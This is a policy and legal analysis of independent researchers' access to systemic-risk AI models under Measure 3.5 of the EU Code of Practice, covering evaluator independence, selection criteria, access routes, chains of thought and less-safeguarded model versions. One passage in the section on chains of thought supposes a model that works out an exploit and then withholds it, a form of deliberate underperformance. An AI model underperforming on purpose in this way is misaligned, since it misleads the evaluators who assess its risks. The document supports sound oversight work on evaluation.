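# Independent researcher access to systemic-risk AI models after release under the EU Code of Practice

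## The law, the Code and the researcher access commitment

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence through the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants, and puts extra duties on companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". It states those duties in only a few lines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 (the Code) sets out in detail how companies can meet them, and each company can choose whether to sign it.

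Under Measure 3.5 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, model providers that sign the chapter (signatories) commit to giving "an adequate number of independent external evaluators" free access to their most capable released models, to the models' intermediate reasoning text and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. This access is meant to produce evidence about risk while a model is on the market. The Act has no equivalent commitment, so a researcher who wants to test a model depends on whether the provider has signed and how firmly the European Commission, the EU's executive, holds signatories to the commitment.

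### Which models the rules cover

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the extra duties, and two definitions in Article 3 help determine who must meet them. A general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its maker brings it to market. Systemic risk is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale to the products and firms that build on the model. The European Commission describes systemic risks more simply as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

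Article 51 provides two routes into the systemic-risk class, as the law firm Steptoe summarises. Under the first, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it is at least as capable as the leading models of the day. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, uses a threshold a hundred times lower, 10^23 FLOP, for counting a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. The amount of computation is only a proxy for capability, and the Commission may adjust the higher threshold without the full legislative procedure, as it explains in its answers to common questions.

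Under the second route, the Commission designates a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, and a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Designation can therefore cover a model that falls below the threshold for training operations.

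### What the Act requires

Article 55(1) imposes four duties on the provider of a systemic-risk model:

1. to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
2. to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
3. to track, document and report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay;
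4. to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

None of the four duties gives outsiders any right to access. The duty to test does not specify who does the testing, so a provider that does it all in house can still meet the wording. Under Article 55, information about a model goes from the company to the regulator, but not to researchers. The confidentiality rules of Article 78 cover the information that authorities obtain this way, including trade secrets.

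The Code's drafters brought independent researchers in through risk assessment. A pre-release assessment goes out of date as users find new uses for a model, so signatories commit to post-market monitoring. From the day they place the model on the market until they withdraw it, they gather information on its capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what its tools and settings allow it to do) and effects. They need this information to decide whether they can still judge the risk acceptable and whether they must update the Model Report, the document in which they justify that judgment to the AI Office. They also promise best efforts to use monitoring to help forecast when their models will pass the highest tier of risk reached so far.

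Measure 3.5 lists eleven example methods of monitoring, including bug bounties, user feedback and watching public forums for patterns of use. One of them is supporting scientific study in collaboration with academia, civil society or independent researchers. Signatories need only take these examples into account. The access commitment that follows the list is firmer, stating that signatories "will provide" the access, although the measure does not quantify "adequate".

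Article 72 of the Act covers post-market monitoring of high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices. It has no bearing on researchers' access to models.

### How far the Code binds

Signing the Code is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it, 13 of them according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter described it, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, as specifying "a way of complying" with one subset of the Act's duties. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs gets less administrative burden and more legal certainty than if it proved compliance by other methods.

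The Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance with the Act, but its statement of objectives recognises that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Code does not give providers a "presumption of conformity", although commentators sometimes say it does. Under this device of EU product law, a product that meets a recognised standard counts as lawful unless an authority shows otherwise. Article 55(2) attaches the presumption to European harmonised standards, which standardisation bodies adopt at the Commission's request, and only to the extent that those standards cover the duties in question. Until a harmonised standard appears, providers "may rely" on codes to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53* contains the same rule for the basic duties of all providers of general-purpose models. The EU's legislators confirmed the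 position on codes when they amended the Act in July 2026, writing in recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

A poor access programme therefore does not by itself put a signatory in breach of the Act. It does weaken the signatory's evidence of compliance, and the Commission may ask it to show by other means that it assesses and mitigates risk properly. A company could also give researchers generous access and still be in breach because its risk assessment fails elsewhere. Reliance on codes is also provisional. If a future harmonised standard left out researcher access, a provider could follow that standard and benefit from the presumption of conformity without having to give outside researchers access.

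The July 2026 amendment also changed the procedure for codes. Under the earlier Article 56(6) of the AI Act, the Commission could give a code "general validity" within the Union by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure that sets out how an EU law is applied. The European Parliament and Council deleted that power, reasoning that instruments with such limited legal effect did not strictly need formal approval. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. Those articles still refer to an "approved" code, a leftover from the old procedure, while recital 41 refers to codes "assessed as adequate".

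### Who has signed

Euronews reported about 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). On 9 September 2026 the European Commission listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition to these 21, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It therefore made the same access commitment as the others, but must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it had declined to sign.

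Probably far fewer than 21 companies have to give researchers access, because the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. A company that neither has nor plans to build such a model may still opt into the chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office then expects the company to specify which of its models the measures will cover.

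A provider of a systemic-risk model that does not sign the Code has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Article 55 does not list what would suffice. Meta could offer researchers access on its own terms, or it could offer none and try to persuade the Commission with other evidence. Reuters noted that companies outside the Code forgo the legal certainty signatories get, and Bertuzzi wrote that signatories could expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act does not penalise the refusal itself, but the prospect of gentler treatment does put pressure on undecided companies. Bertuzzi also reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, which overstates the law.

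### From application to publication

Suppose a university group wants to measure how much a released model helps someone plan a cyberattack. The group applies under the criteria for assessing applications, which the signatory must have published and which must be suitable. To qualify, the group must be independent, with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and no signatory control over its conclusions. The signatory selects the evaluators. Measure 3.5 sets no minimum number of evaluators and no deadline for answering an application.

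A successful applicant receives free access to the version on the market that is most capable for the risk in question, here cyberattacks, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations. Access includes the marketed version's chains of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer) where these are available. Criteria, numbers of evaluators and security measures may differ for each kind of access, so a signatory can admit many groups to the public version and very few to the one with the fewest mitigations. It may provide access through an API (a programming interface for sending queries to the model), give access on site, supply the hardware, or publish the model's parameters for download. The commitment does not apply to a "similarly safe or safer model", which is one that adds no material risk of the same kind compared with a reference model already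 judged safe.

Once testing begins, the signatory may access, store and analyse the results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk from the model. It may not train its models on the group's inputs or outputs without express permission.

The group then submits its findings through the signatory's public procedure for responsible vulnerability disclosure. The signatory can delay publication for no more than 30 business days from the date it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk. The signatory promises not to retaliate by legal or technical means, as long as the group has met five conditions on matters such as user data, disruption of the service and public safety. The signatory also takes the findings into account when deciding whether the risk is still acceptable. A small or medium-sized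 signatory, or a somewhat larger "small mid-cap", may ask the AI Office for support with all this.

### Two other routes for outside testing

Outsiders also test systemic-risk models under two other arrangements that are easily confused with the access commitment. One is in Appendix 3.5 of the Code, while the access commitment is in Measure 3.5.

| | Access commitment | Pre-release external evaluation | Commission evaluation |
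|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Measure 3.5 of the Code | Appendix 3.5 of the Code | Article 92 of the AI Act |
| Whom it binds | Signatories | Signatories | All providers of general-purpose models |
| When | While the model is on the market | During a full risk assessment, notably before release | When the grounds in Article 92 exist |
| Who starts it | The researcher, by applying | The signatory | The AI Office |
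| Who chooses the testers | The signatory, under published criteria | The signatory | The Commission |

External evaluation before release is part of the signatory's own decision on whether to release the model. The signatory runs a full risk assessment at least before it places a model on the market, and again later if the grounds for its earlier judgment no longer hold. Qualified outsiders must evaluate the model as part of that assessment, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", or the signatory searched early but could not appoint anyone suitable. These evaluators work to the launch timetable, whereas the access commitment lets researchers pursue questions that arise only once the public is using the model.

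Article 92 is the only one of these provisions that can legally compel a provider to give access. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model, after consulting the Board, either to check a provider's compliance when the information the Office has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access through APIs or other technical means, including source code, and must state its reasons, a time limit and the fines for not providing access. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. The appointed experts may well include academics, but they would be carrying out the Commission's inquiry,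 not their own. This is the only form of external testing in the table that a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, cannot decline.

The 2026 amendment left Article 92 unchanged and added similar powers over AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. When the same company develops both a system and its underlying model, the AI Office is now the sole supervisor, with some exceptions. It can order access to those systems and appoint independent external experts. The amendment does not give researchers acting on their own account a right of access.

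### When the rules apply

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not request information, demand access to models or recall them until 2 August 2026. The AI Act's *Article 92* took effect on the same date. In the meantime, the AI Office acknowledged in the European Commission's answers on signing the Code that signatories might need some time to implement the measures in full.

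Judging by its recitals, the amending law did not change this timetable. The postponements explained there concern high-risk systems and the marking of AI-generated content. The law was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and entered into force three days later. It amends no articles between Articles 50 and 56 or between Articles 77 and 95, so the classification of systemic-risk models and the four duties of their providers are unchanged.

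Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply with the AI Act, until 2 August 2027. Before then, researchers cannot cite Article 55 as the legal duty behind a request for access to one of these models, and by that date the provider may have withdrawn it.

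## Who counts as an independent external evaluator

A researcher who wants access under Measure 3.5 must meet the definition of "independent external" in the glossary of the Safety and Security chapter, which is the same for every signatory. The researcher must also meet selection criteria that each signatory writes for itself.

### The definition in the glossary

The definition covers "a natural or legal person", so individuals can qualify as well as organisations. The evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, and the same goes for companies related to the signatory as subsidiaries or associates. The signatory must also have no other control over what the evaluator concludes or recommends.

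The Code does not explain what it means by financial, operational or management dependence. On an ordinary reading, evaluators depend financially on a signatory if losing its money would put their work at risk. They depend on it operationally if they cannot function without its staff or equipment, and in management if it can appoint or instruct their leaders. On that reading, a consultancy with the signatory as one of its fifty clients is not financially dependent on it, because the consultancy would survive losing the contract. The Code sets no threshold, such as a share of annual income, at which a tie becomes dependence.

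Operational dependence is the hardest of these to apply, because anyone who tests a closed model normally runs the tests on the provider's servers. If that counted, hardly anyone outside the company could qualify and the access commitment would have almost no effect, so the access that Measure 3.5 itself provides must fall outside the definition. That access still puts evaluators under pressure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work about "structural capture", in which researchers who rely on industry infrastructure feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might make them lose future access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes today's evaluators as dependent on company goodwill, and sets the goal that their access and finances should be secure whatever they find. The Code's non-retaliation commitment partly serves that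 goal, but it is much less clear that it would stop a signatory from quietly passing over a critical group when the next model comes out.

The clause on control ends with the words "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies". These are requirements rather than examples, because the Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires. An independent evaluator therefore needs a contract that prevents the signatory from controlling the evaluator's conclusions, and a policy on conflicts of interest. The text does not specify who writes the policy or what makes it "suitable".

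These policies matter a good deal because the rest of the definition has two gaps. First, it is in the present tense, so it does not obviously exclude an evaluator who left the signatory's staff last month or is negotiating for a job there. Second, it covers only ties to the signatory and its related companies. A testing firm funded entirely by one AI company would still count as independent of that company's competitors, although its funder would gain from a damaging report on them.

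### How signatories choose among applicants

The published criteria must be "suitable" and the number of evaluators "adequate". The glossary defines neither word, but the stated purpose of the access is to facilitate post-market monitoring. Criteria are therefore suitable if they pick out people who can produce useful information about risk. A criterion that favoured applicants whose past publications were friendly to the provider would not be suitable.

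The same purpose partly clarifies what "adequate number" means. The commitment applies to each systemic risk separately, and the Code names four that every signatory to the chapter must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Ten cybersecurity specialists would not be an adequate number for a model that also raised concerns about manipulation. On this reading, a signatory needs more than one competent evaluator for each risk, since the text uses the plural. This minimum is low, and a signatory could defend almost any number above it.

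The criteria and the number may differ for each kind of access, with good reason. Anyone with an account can usually query the marketed version already, so a signatory that admits a weak applicant loses little beyond the cost of the computation. A version that answers dangerous requests could do harm in the wrong hands, so a signatory can justify strict checks for it that would be unreasonable for the marketed version.

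Signatories choose their own evaluators, and no public authority takes part. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a body that would vet, approve and periodically review third-party evaluators, and would set standards for their conduct, on the model of the US board that oversees company auditors. The Code has no such body, whereas under the Digital Services Act (DSA) a national authority approves the researchers who get access to non-public platform data. A signatory can therefore prefer a competent but cautious group to an equally competent one with a history of awkward findings.

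The Code gives rejected applicants no appeal and no right to reasons. It also sets no deadline for a reply, so a signatory can refuse an application by leaving it unanswered. Companies replace their leading models quickly, and a group that waits six months for a reply may find that few people still use the model it asked to study. The AI Office is the only outside check on these decisions. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and show the Office on request how they adhere to the chapter, so the Office could ask how many people applied and why the signatory turned them down.

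The text does not require evaluators to live in the EU or work at a university. A freelance security researcher in Nairobi fits the definition as well as a professor in Leuven does. Nothing expressly prevents a signatory from adding a residence or affiliation requirement, but it would have to defend the requirement as suitable. That would be difficult for the marketed version of a model, but for the least protected version, a signatory might plausibly argue that it can vet an employee of an established institution more reliably than an unaffiliated researcher.

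### The qualifications in Appendix 3.5

The Code is more specific about the outsiders who evaluate a model as part of a full risk assessment, notably before release. Appendix 3.5 requires these evaluators to be "adequately qualified", which means that they must:

- have significant expertise in the risk concerned, and be skilled and experienced in evaluating models;
- have appropriate internal and external information security protocols;
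- have agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if they need access to it.

Appendix 3.4 also lists indicative qualifications for evaluation teams, such as a relevant PhD or peer-reviewed publications, the design of a published and recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field.

The wording of the Code suggests that the list in Appendix 3.5 does not govern Measure 3.5. The opening of Appendix 3 limits it to the evaluations that signatories carry out during a full risk assessment, and Measure 3.5 does not include the phrase "adequately qualified". A signatory might still argue that the list applies, since both provisions concern "independent external evaluators" and it would be odd to trust less qualified people with equally sensitive access.

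The two provisions also treat a shortage of candidates differently. Appendix 3.5 makes an exception for a signatory whose search for evaluators fails, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days, but the signatory must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. Demanding qualifications are reasonable with that exception in place. Measure 3.5 has no equivalent, so a signatory that set qualifications no candidate could meet would fail to provide the access it had promised.

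Monitoring also benefits from a wider range of people, because the signatory wants to learn what the pre-release testers missed. A linguist who notices that a model manipulates speakers of a small language may never have run a formal evaluation, and so would not meet the first criterion on the list.

The better view is therefore that the list does not bind applicants under Measure 3.5, but that signatories may apply some of its criteria where the type of access justifies it. Information security is an obvious criterion for access to the model version with the fewest mitigations. Confidentiality needs more care because an agreement to protect a company's trade secrets is compatible with Measure 3.5, but one that also covered the findings would defeat the limit of 30 business days on delaying publication.

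### Five applicants

Whether a university group with a research grant from the provider counts as independent can depend on who the applicant is. If the university applies, the grant is a tiny share of its budget, but if the professor applies and the grant pays for most of the group, dependence is plausible. It makes sense to look at the people who will do the testing, because otherwise any group could make its financial ties look negligible by applying through a large host. The terms of the grant matter too. Adan and colleagues treat evaluators as controlling their own resources if they hold those resources for the whole funded period and no provider can withdraw them at its discretion. By that standard, a grant paid in advance is compatible with independence if the provider has no say over topics or results. A grant that pays for key posts and is renewed each year at the provider's discretion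 probably is not.

The second applicant is a non-profit that receives free credits (prepaid use of the provider's models). METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, describes such an arrangement on its *Featured Research* page. It does not accept compensation for the testing, but Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access and tokens (the units in which companies measure and charge for use). Credits for testing cannot count against an applicant, because Measure 3.5 already requires the signatory to give free access. But METR also receives tokens for research and engineering, and an organisation that ran all its daily work on donated credits could come to depend on them. Adan and colleagues class provider credits as giving an evaluator only partial control over its resources, and philanthropic grants as giving it full control. A non-profit with credits should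 normally qualify, and its case is stronger if it could afford to buy the same service elsewhere.

A firm should not be disqualified merely because the provider has paid it for earlier tests. The same definition of independence applies to pre-release evaluation, for which signatories engage outside evaluators and must give them adequate resources. If any fee ruled out independence, commercial firms could hardly ever do the work that Appendix 3.5 requires. A finished contract is weaker evidence of dependence than a current one, but a firm that earns half its income from the provider and hopes for more has a reason to be lenient. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common assessment fund, on the grounds that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the field. Such a fund would weaken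 the link between a company's payment and an evaluator's report, although the industry would still be paying.

A journalist satisfies the definition more easily than most academics, since the Code does not require a university post and a newspaper rarely depends on an AI company. A publisher that relies heavily on income from licensing its articles to the provider would be an exception. The journalist would need a conflict-of-interest policy, which a newsroom's ethics code could provide. Being selected is harder, because a signatory may reasonably ask whether the applicant can evaluate a model. A reporter who wants to try a few striking prompts for a story would contribute little to assessing systemic risk. A data journalist with a systematic test of election misinformation would contribute much more, and should have a fair claim to at least the marketed version.

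The last applicant is a government institute. The definition covers only ties to the signatory, so direction by a minister does not affect the institute's independence, and public funding counts in its favour. But an institute can be independent by this definition and still be unable to test much. Adan and colleagues studied three joint testing exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests, and the means to keep doing so, as part of independent evaluation. The Code's definition includes neither, though free access would help such an institute run and repeat tests.

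### The AI Office's scoring proposal

In summer 2026 the AI Office began work on more precise requirements. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited experts to an online workshop, tentatively set for 15 July, on how independent and qualified outside organisations should be to evaluate models under the Code. Applicants had to show experience of high-quality systemic-risk evaluations or a record of thought leadership on the subject. The call excluded the scientific panel and the experts whom the Commission may appoint under Article 92 of the AI Act.

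Members of the AI Office's Network of Evaluators whose work focused on the topic could apply simply by stating their membership. The European Commission describes the network as a group of research institutions, businesses and public bodies working on better methods for evaluating general-purpose models. It grew out of a December 2024 workshop attended by more than 70 organisations, and people joined by giving their consent there or at a second workshop on 28 April 2025. Membership is therefore not an accreditation, and no signatory has to admit someone because of it, though it may help an applicant show experience.

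The workshop took place on 15 July as planned. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, the AI Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 took part. The Office presented a proposal that would contribute to a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants were broadly positive but raised some concerns and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence, terms the glossary leaves open. The Office replied in a written report but describes the views in it as current and subject to change, so the proposal is not yet a settled requirement.

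The glossary requires "no" dependence, which an applicant either satisfies or does not, whereas a score would allow for degrees of independence. A score would suit cases like the university grant much better, but it would need a threshold. The Commission also writes that evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational "influence", a broader term than "dependence". If the Office applied it strictly, the firm with a finished contract and the non-profit with free credits would both find it harder to show that they are independent.

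It is uncertain how much of this will apply to Measure 3.5. The call focused on evaluators whom providers engage, which is the situation in Appendix 3.5, and it referred to requirements for organisations, although the definition also covers individuals. But both provisions use the same definition of independence, and the Office could hardly read it differently before and after release. The scores for qualifications, however, would in practice add the requirements that the text leaves out if signatories copied them into their criteria for Measure 3.5.

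### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

Evaluators had already written their own standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Stosz, Elmgren, Foster and colleagues drew it up for the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, which released it on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI systems, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, which also gives the release date.

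AEF-1 consists of a set of conditions and a checklist to complete for each evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need:

- sufficient technical access, which means at least the freedom to put open-ended queries to the model and ideally access to its internals;
- enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests;
- enough time for a thorough assessment;
- autonomy over the scope and methods of the evaluation and the presentation of the results.

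Further clauses require that the provider did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. The Code's definition describes the evaluator's status and must be met before access begins, while AEF-1 describes how a particular evaluation went, so readers can check the results against it. A signatory could sensibly use both by selecting applicants under the definition and asking them to publish a completed checklist with their findings.

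In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) sharply criticises the checklist's employment question for covering only staff who work for the provider or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. The question therefore leaves out pending job offers, recent resignations and completed consultancies. He cites an assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, while the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". Scientific journals commonly consider past interests as well. *PNAS*, for example, treats those from the previous 48 months as relevant.

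Bak-Coleman's second main objection concerns competitors. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's equity stake in them, but its clause on control mentions only the provider of the system under test. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its assessors. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

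Both criticisms also apply to the Code's definition. Under the glossary, Goodfire would be independent of OpenAI no matter how much of Goodfire Anthropic owned. For an Anthropic model, Goodfire's independence would depend on whether the investment made it dependent on Anthropic or an associate of Anthropic. The Code does make a conflict-of-interest policy part of the definition, and a signatory could fill both gaps by publishing criteria that cover the previous four years, job negotiations and money from competitors.

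The AI Evaluator Forum's later *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets stricter rules for evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators' organisations or have other significant commercial business with them, and evaluators should accept no payment that depends on their findings. The rule on commercial business is stricter than the Code's definition. It would suit access to the least protected versions, because few evaluators will have that access and each report will matter more, but applying it to the marketed version would exclude useful firms for little gain.

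In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the forum's members meet their own standard of independence, citing overlapping boards, former AI company staff and funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. These links do not prove that any evaluation was biased, and most would not make a member dependent on a signatory. But they suggest that a signatory that admitted only the forum's twelve members would get a narrower range of views than the number implies.

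### The objection that such norms are premature

Industry lobbyists opposed detailed requirements for evaluators while the Code was being drafted. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that the AI Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing, so the Code should encourage outside assessment without requiring it. The paper says that the science of evaluation is young, expert assessors are few, and nobody has yet developed standards for judging their readiness. It argues that setting qualifications before there is evidence that they matter could exclude people with unusual backgrounds, and it makes the same objection to the PhD as a qualification for internal teams.

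If experts disagree about what a good evaluation looks like, a list of credentials may well select for the wrong qualities. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), AI companies and outside evaluators both conceded that their methods fall far short of ensuring that systems behave as people intend.

The paper addressed the third draft, and the final text resolves part of its criticism. A PhD is now one of several indicative qualifications, alongside equivalent research or engineering experience, and the exception for failed searches deals with a shortage of assessors. External evaluation remained compulsory in principle. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed that requirement because outside assessment brings in broader expertise and helps the public trust that the results are objective. Standards such as AEF-1 have also begun to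 appear since the paper was written. NAAIMES (2026), an international measurement network that includes the EU, has issued a best-practice document that describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

The objection also confuses competence with independence. It may be too early to know which credentials make a good evaluator of AI models, but it is already possible to ask who pays them. Medical journals have dealt with conflicts of interest for decades, and Bak-Coleman notes that their international editors' committee has a policy on them that is about a page long. The worry about excluding people with unusual backgrounds is a reason to keep the competence criteria for the marketed version broad, and gives a signatory no reason to admit fewer people.

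## What access providers must give, and what "free" covers

Under Measure 3.5, signatories commit to giving evaluators, for each systemic risk under study, the most capable version on the market, the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations (such as a helpful-only version, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests), and both versions' chains of thought where available. Providers sell many variants of their models and charge by the token, so the value of this access depends on which versions qualify and how much use the signatory pays for.

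### One model, many versions

The Code's glossary treats a model as a family of versions, which may differ in their fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), tools or safeguards. The signatory therefore has to identify the most capable version for each risk. A version that can run code may be the most capable for cyberattacks, while one with a natural-sounding voice is better at manipulating people. Applicants can rarely check the choice, because the signatory holds most of the test results.

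The ranking can also depend on the test. OpenAI made GPT‑5.6‑Cyber by training its general model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, further for security work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the specialised version was better at turning known software flaws into working exploits on a benchmark called ExploitGym. On ExploitBench, a harder benchmark, the general version scored highest when each attempt was limited to 300 turns, and raising the limit to 600 narrowed the gap. The general version also scored higher at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to the specialised version's shorter reports. Measure 3.5 refers to "model version(s)", so a signatory with mixed results like these can and should offer both versions.

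For chains of thought, "if available" could mean available to ordinary users or available to the signatory. The second reading is better, because Measure 3.5's list of monitoring methods includes hidden chains of thought as something third parties cannot see, and evaluators would gain nothing from a promise of text that every user can already read. On this reading, the condition excludes only models that write no intermediate reasoning or whose reasoning the signatory cannot retrieve. A summary prepared for users would not be enough.

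Evaluators need the full text of a model's chain of thought because it helps them interpret failures. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that chains of thought can help distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit on what the model can do. If a model fails to write an exploit, its reasoning may show that it misunderstood the flaw, or that it worked out the answer and then withheld it. This evidence is imperfect, since the written reasoning may leave out what matters.

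### Four ways to deliver the access

Measure 3.5 allows four access routes. An API is the simplest for most studies because the evaluator needs only an account and the parameters stay on the provider's servers.

On-premise access suits versions the signatory does not want to expose to the internet. The Code adds "including transport" in brackets, which most naturally means the signatory also pays for travel. Hardware from the signatory could help an evaluator who does not want to send sensitive test questions, such as ones about pathogens, to the company's servers. Published parameters let evaluators examine and modify the whole model, but evaluators have to find computers powerful enough to run it.

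The signatory may choose the access route "as appropriate", which the glossary ties to the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. It could reasonably require researchers to work in a secure room when testing a version that answers requests for help with cyberattacks. It would be much harder to justify making researchers travel from Estonia to California to test a chatbot that any developer can already query through an API.

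### When only selected customers get the strongest version

GPT‑6 Astra is a hard case. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would get it within days.

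Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the broadly released version of Astra does secure code review and patching but refuses more advanced requests, such as creating proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI reserved the advanced functions for a small group of "alpha testers" and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, a tier of its programme for approved cyber defenders. If a researcher asks to study Astra's cyber risk, OpenAI has to decide whether the version on the market is the one that refuses these requests or the one that the selected customers use.

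A company can put a version of a model on the market even if it supplies that version only to selected customers. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a company makes a model available on the market when, as part of a commercial activity, it supplies the model in the EU for others to use or distribute, even if nobody pays. The European Commission gives APIs, downloads and cloud services as examples of how a model first reaches the market. The law firm Freshfields lists more examples from the Commission's guidelines, including copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure. A company might do that for a single customer, so the definition can hardly require the model to be open to everyone.

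The supply must take place in the Union. Fortune (2026) reported that the alpha testers included the US government and companies protecting critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. If none of them used Astra in the EU, the version with full cyber functions was not yet on the EU market. In *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had given ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland access to its cyber models. This shows that OpenAI supplied some cyber models in the Union, though not necessarily Astra with its full functions.

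OpenAI might reply that a trial with a few testers is not a commercial activity. That is somewhat plausible while the testers are mainly helping to finish the product, but not once they use the model in their daily work, particularly as Fortune described sales for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream for the company.

A second possible reply is that Astra has the same abilities for every customer and merely refuses more often for some. But the glossary counts versions with different safety mitigations as different versions, and OpenAI's own testing shows why the difference matters. Its published exploit results for Astra reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default configuration. For the earlier GPT‑5.6 models, OpenAI measured how often each version carried out requests for advanced cyber work:

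| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, default safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue access | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the model but leaves its trained refusals in place, which explains why the first two figures are so close. A researcher with only the default version would have learned mostly about refusals, and very little about what the model could do for an attacker who got past them.

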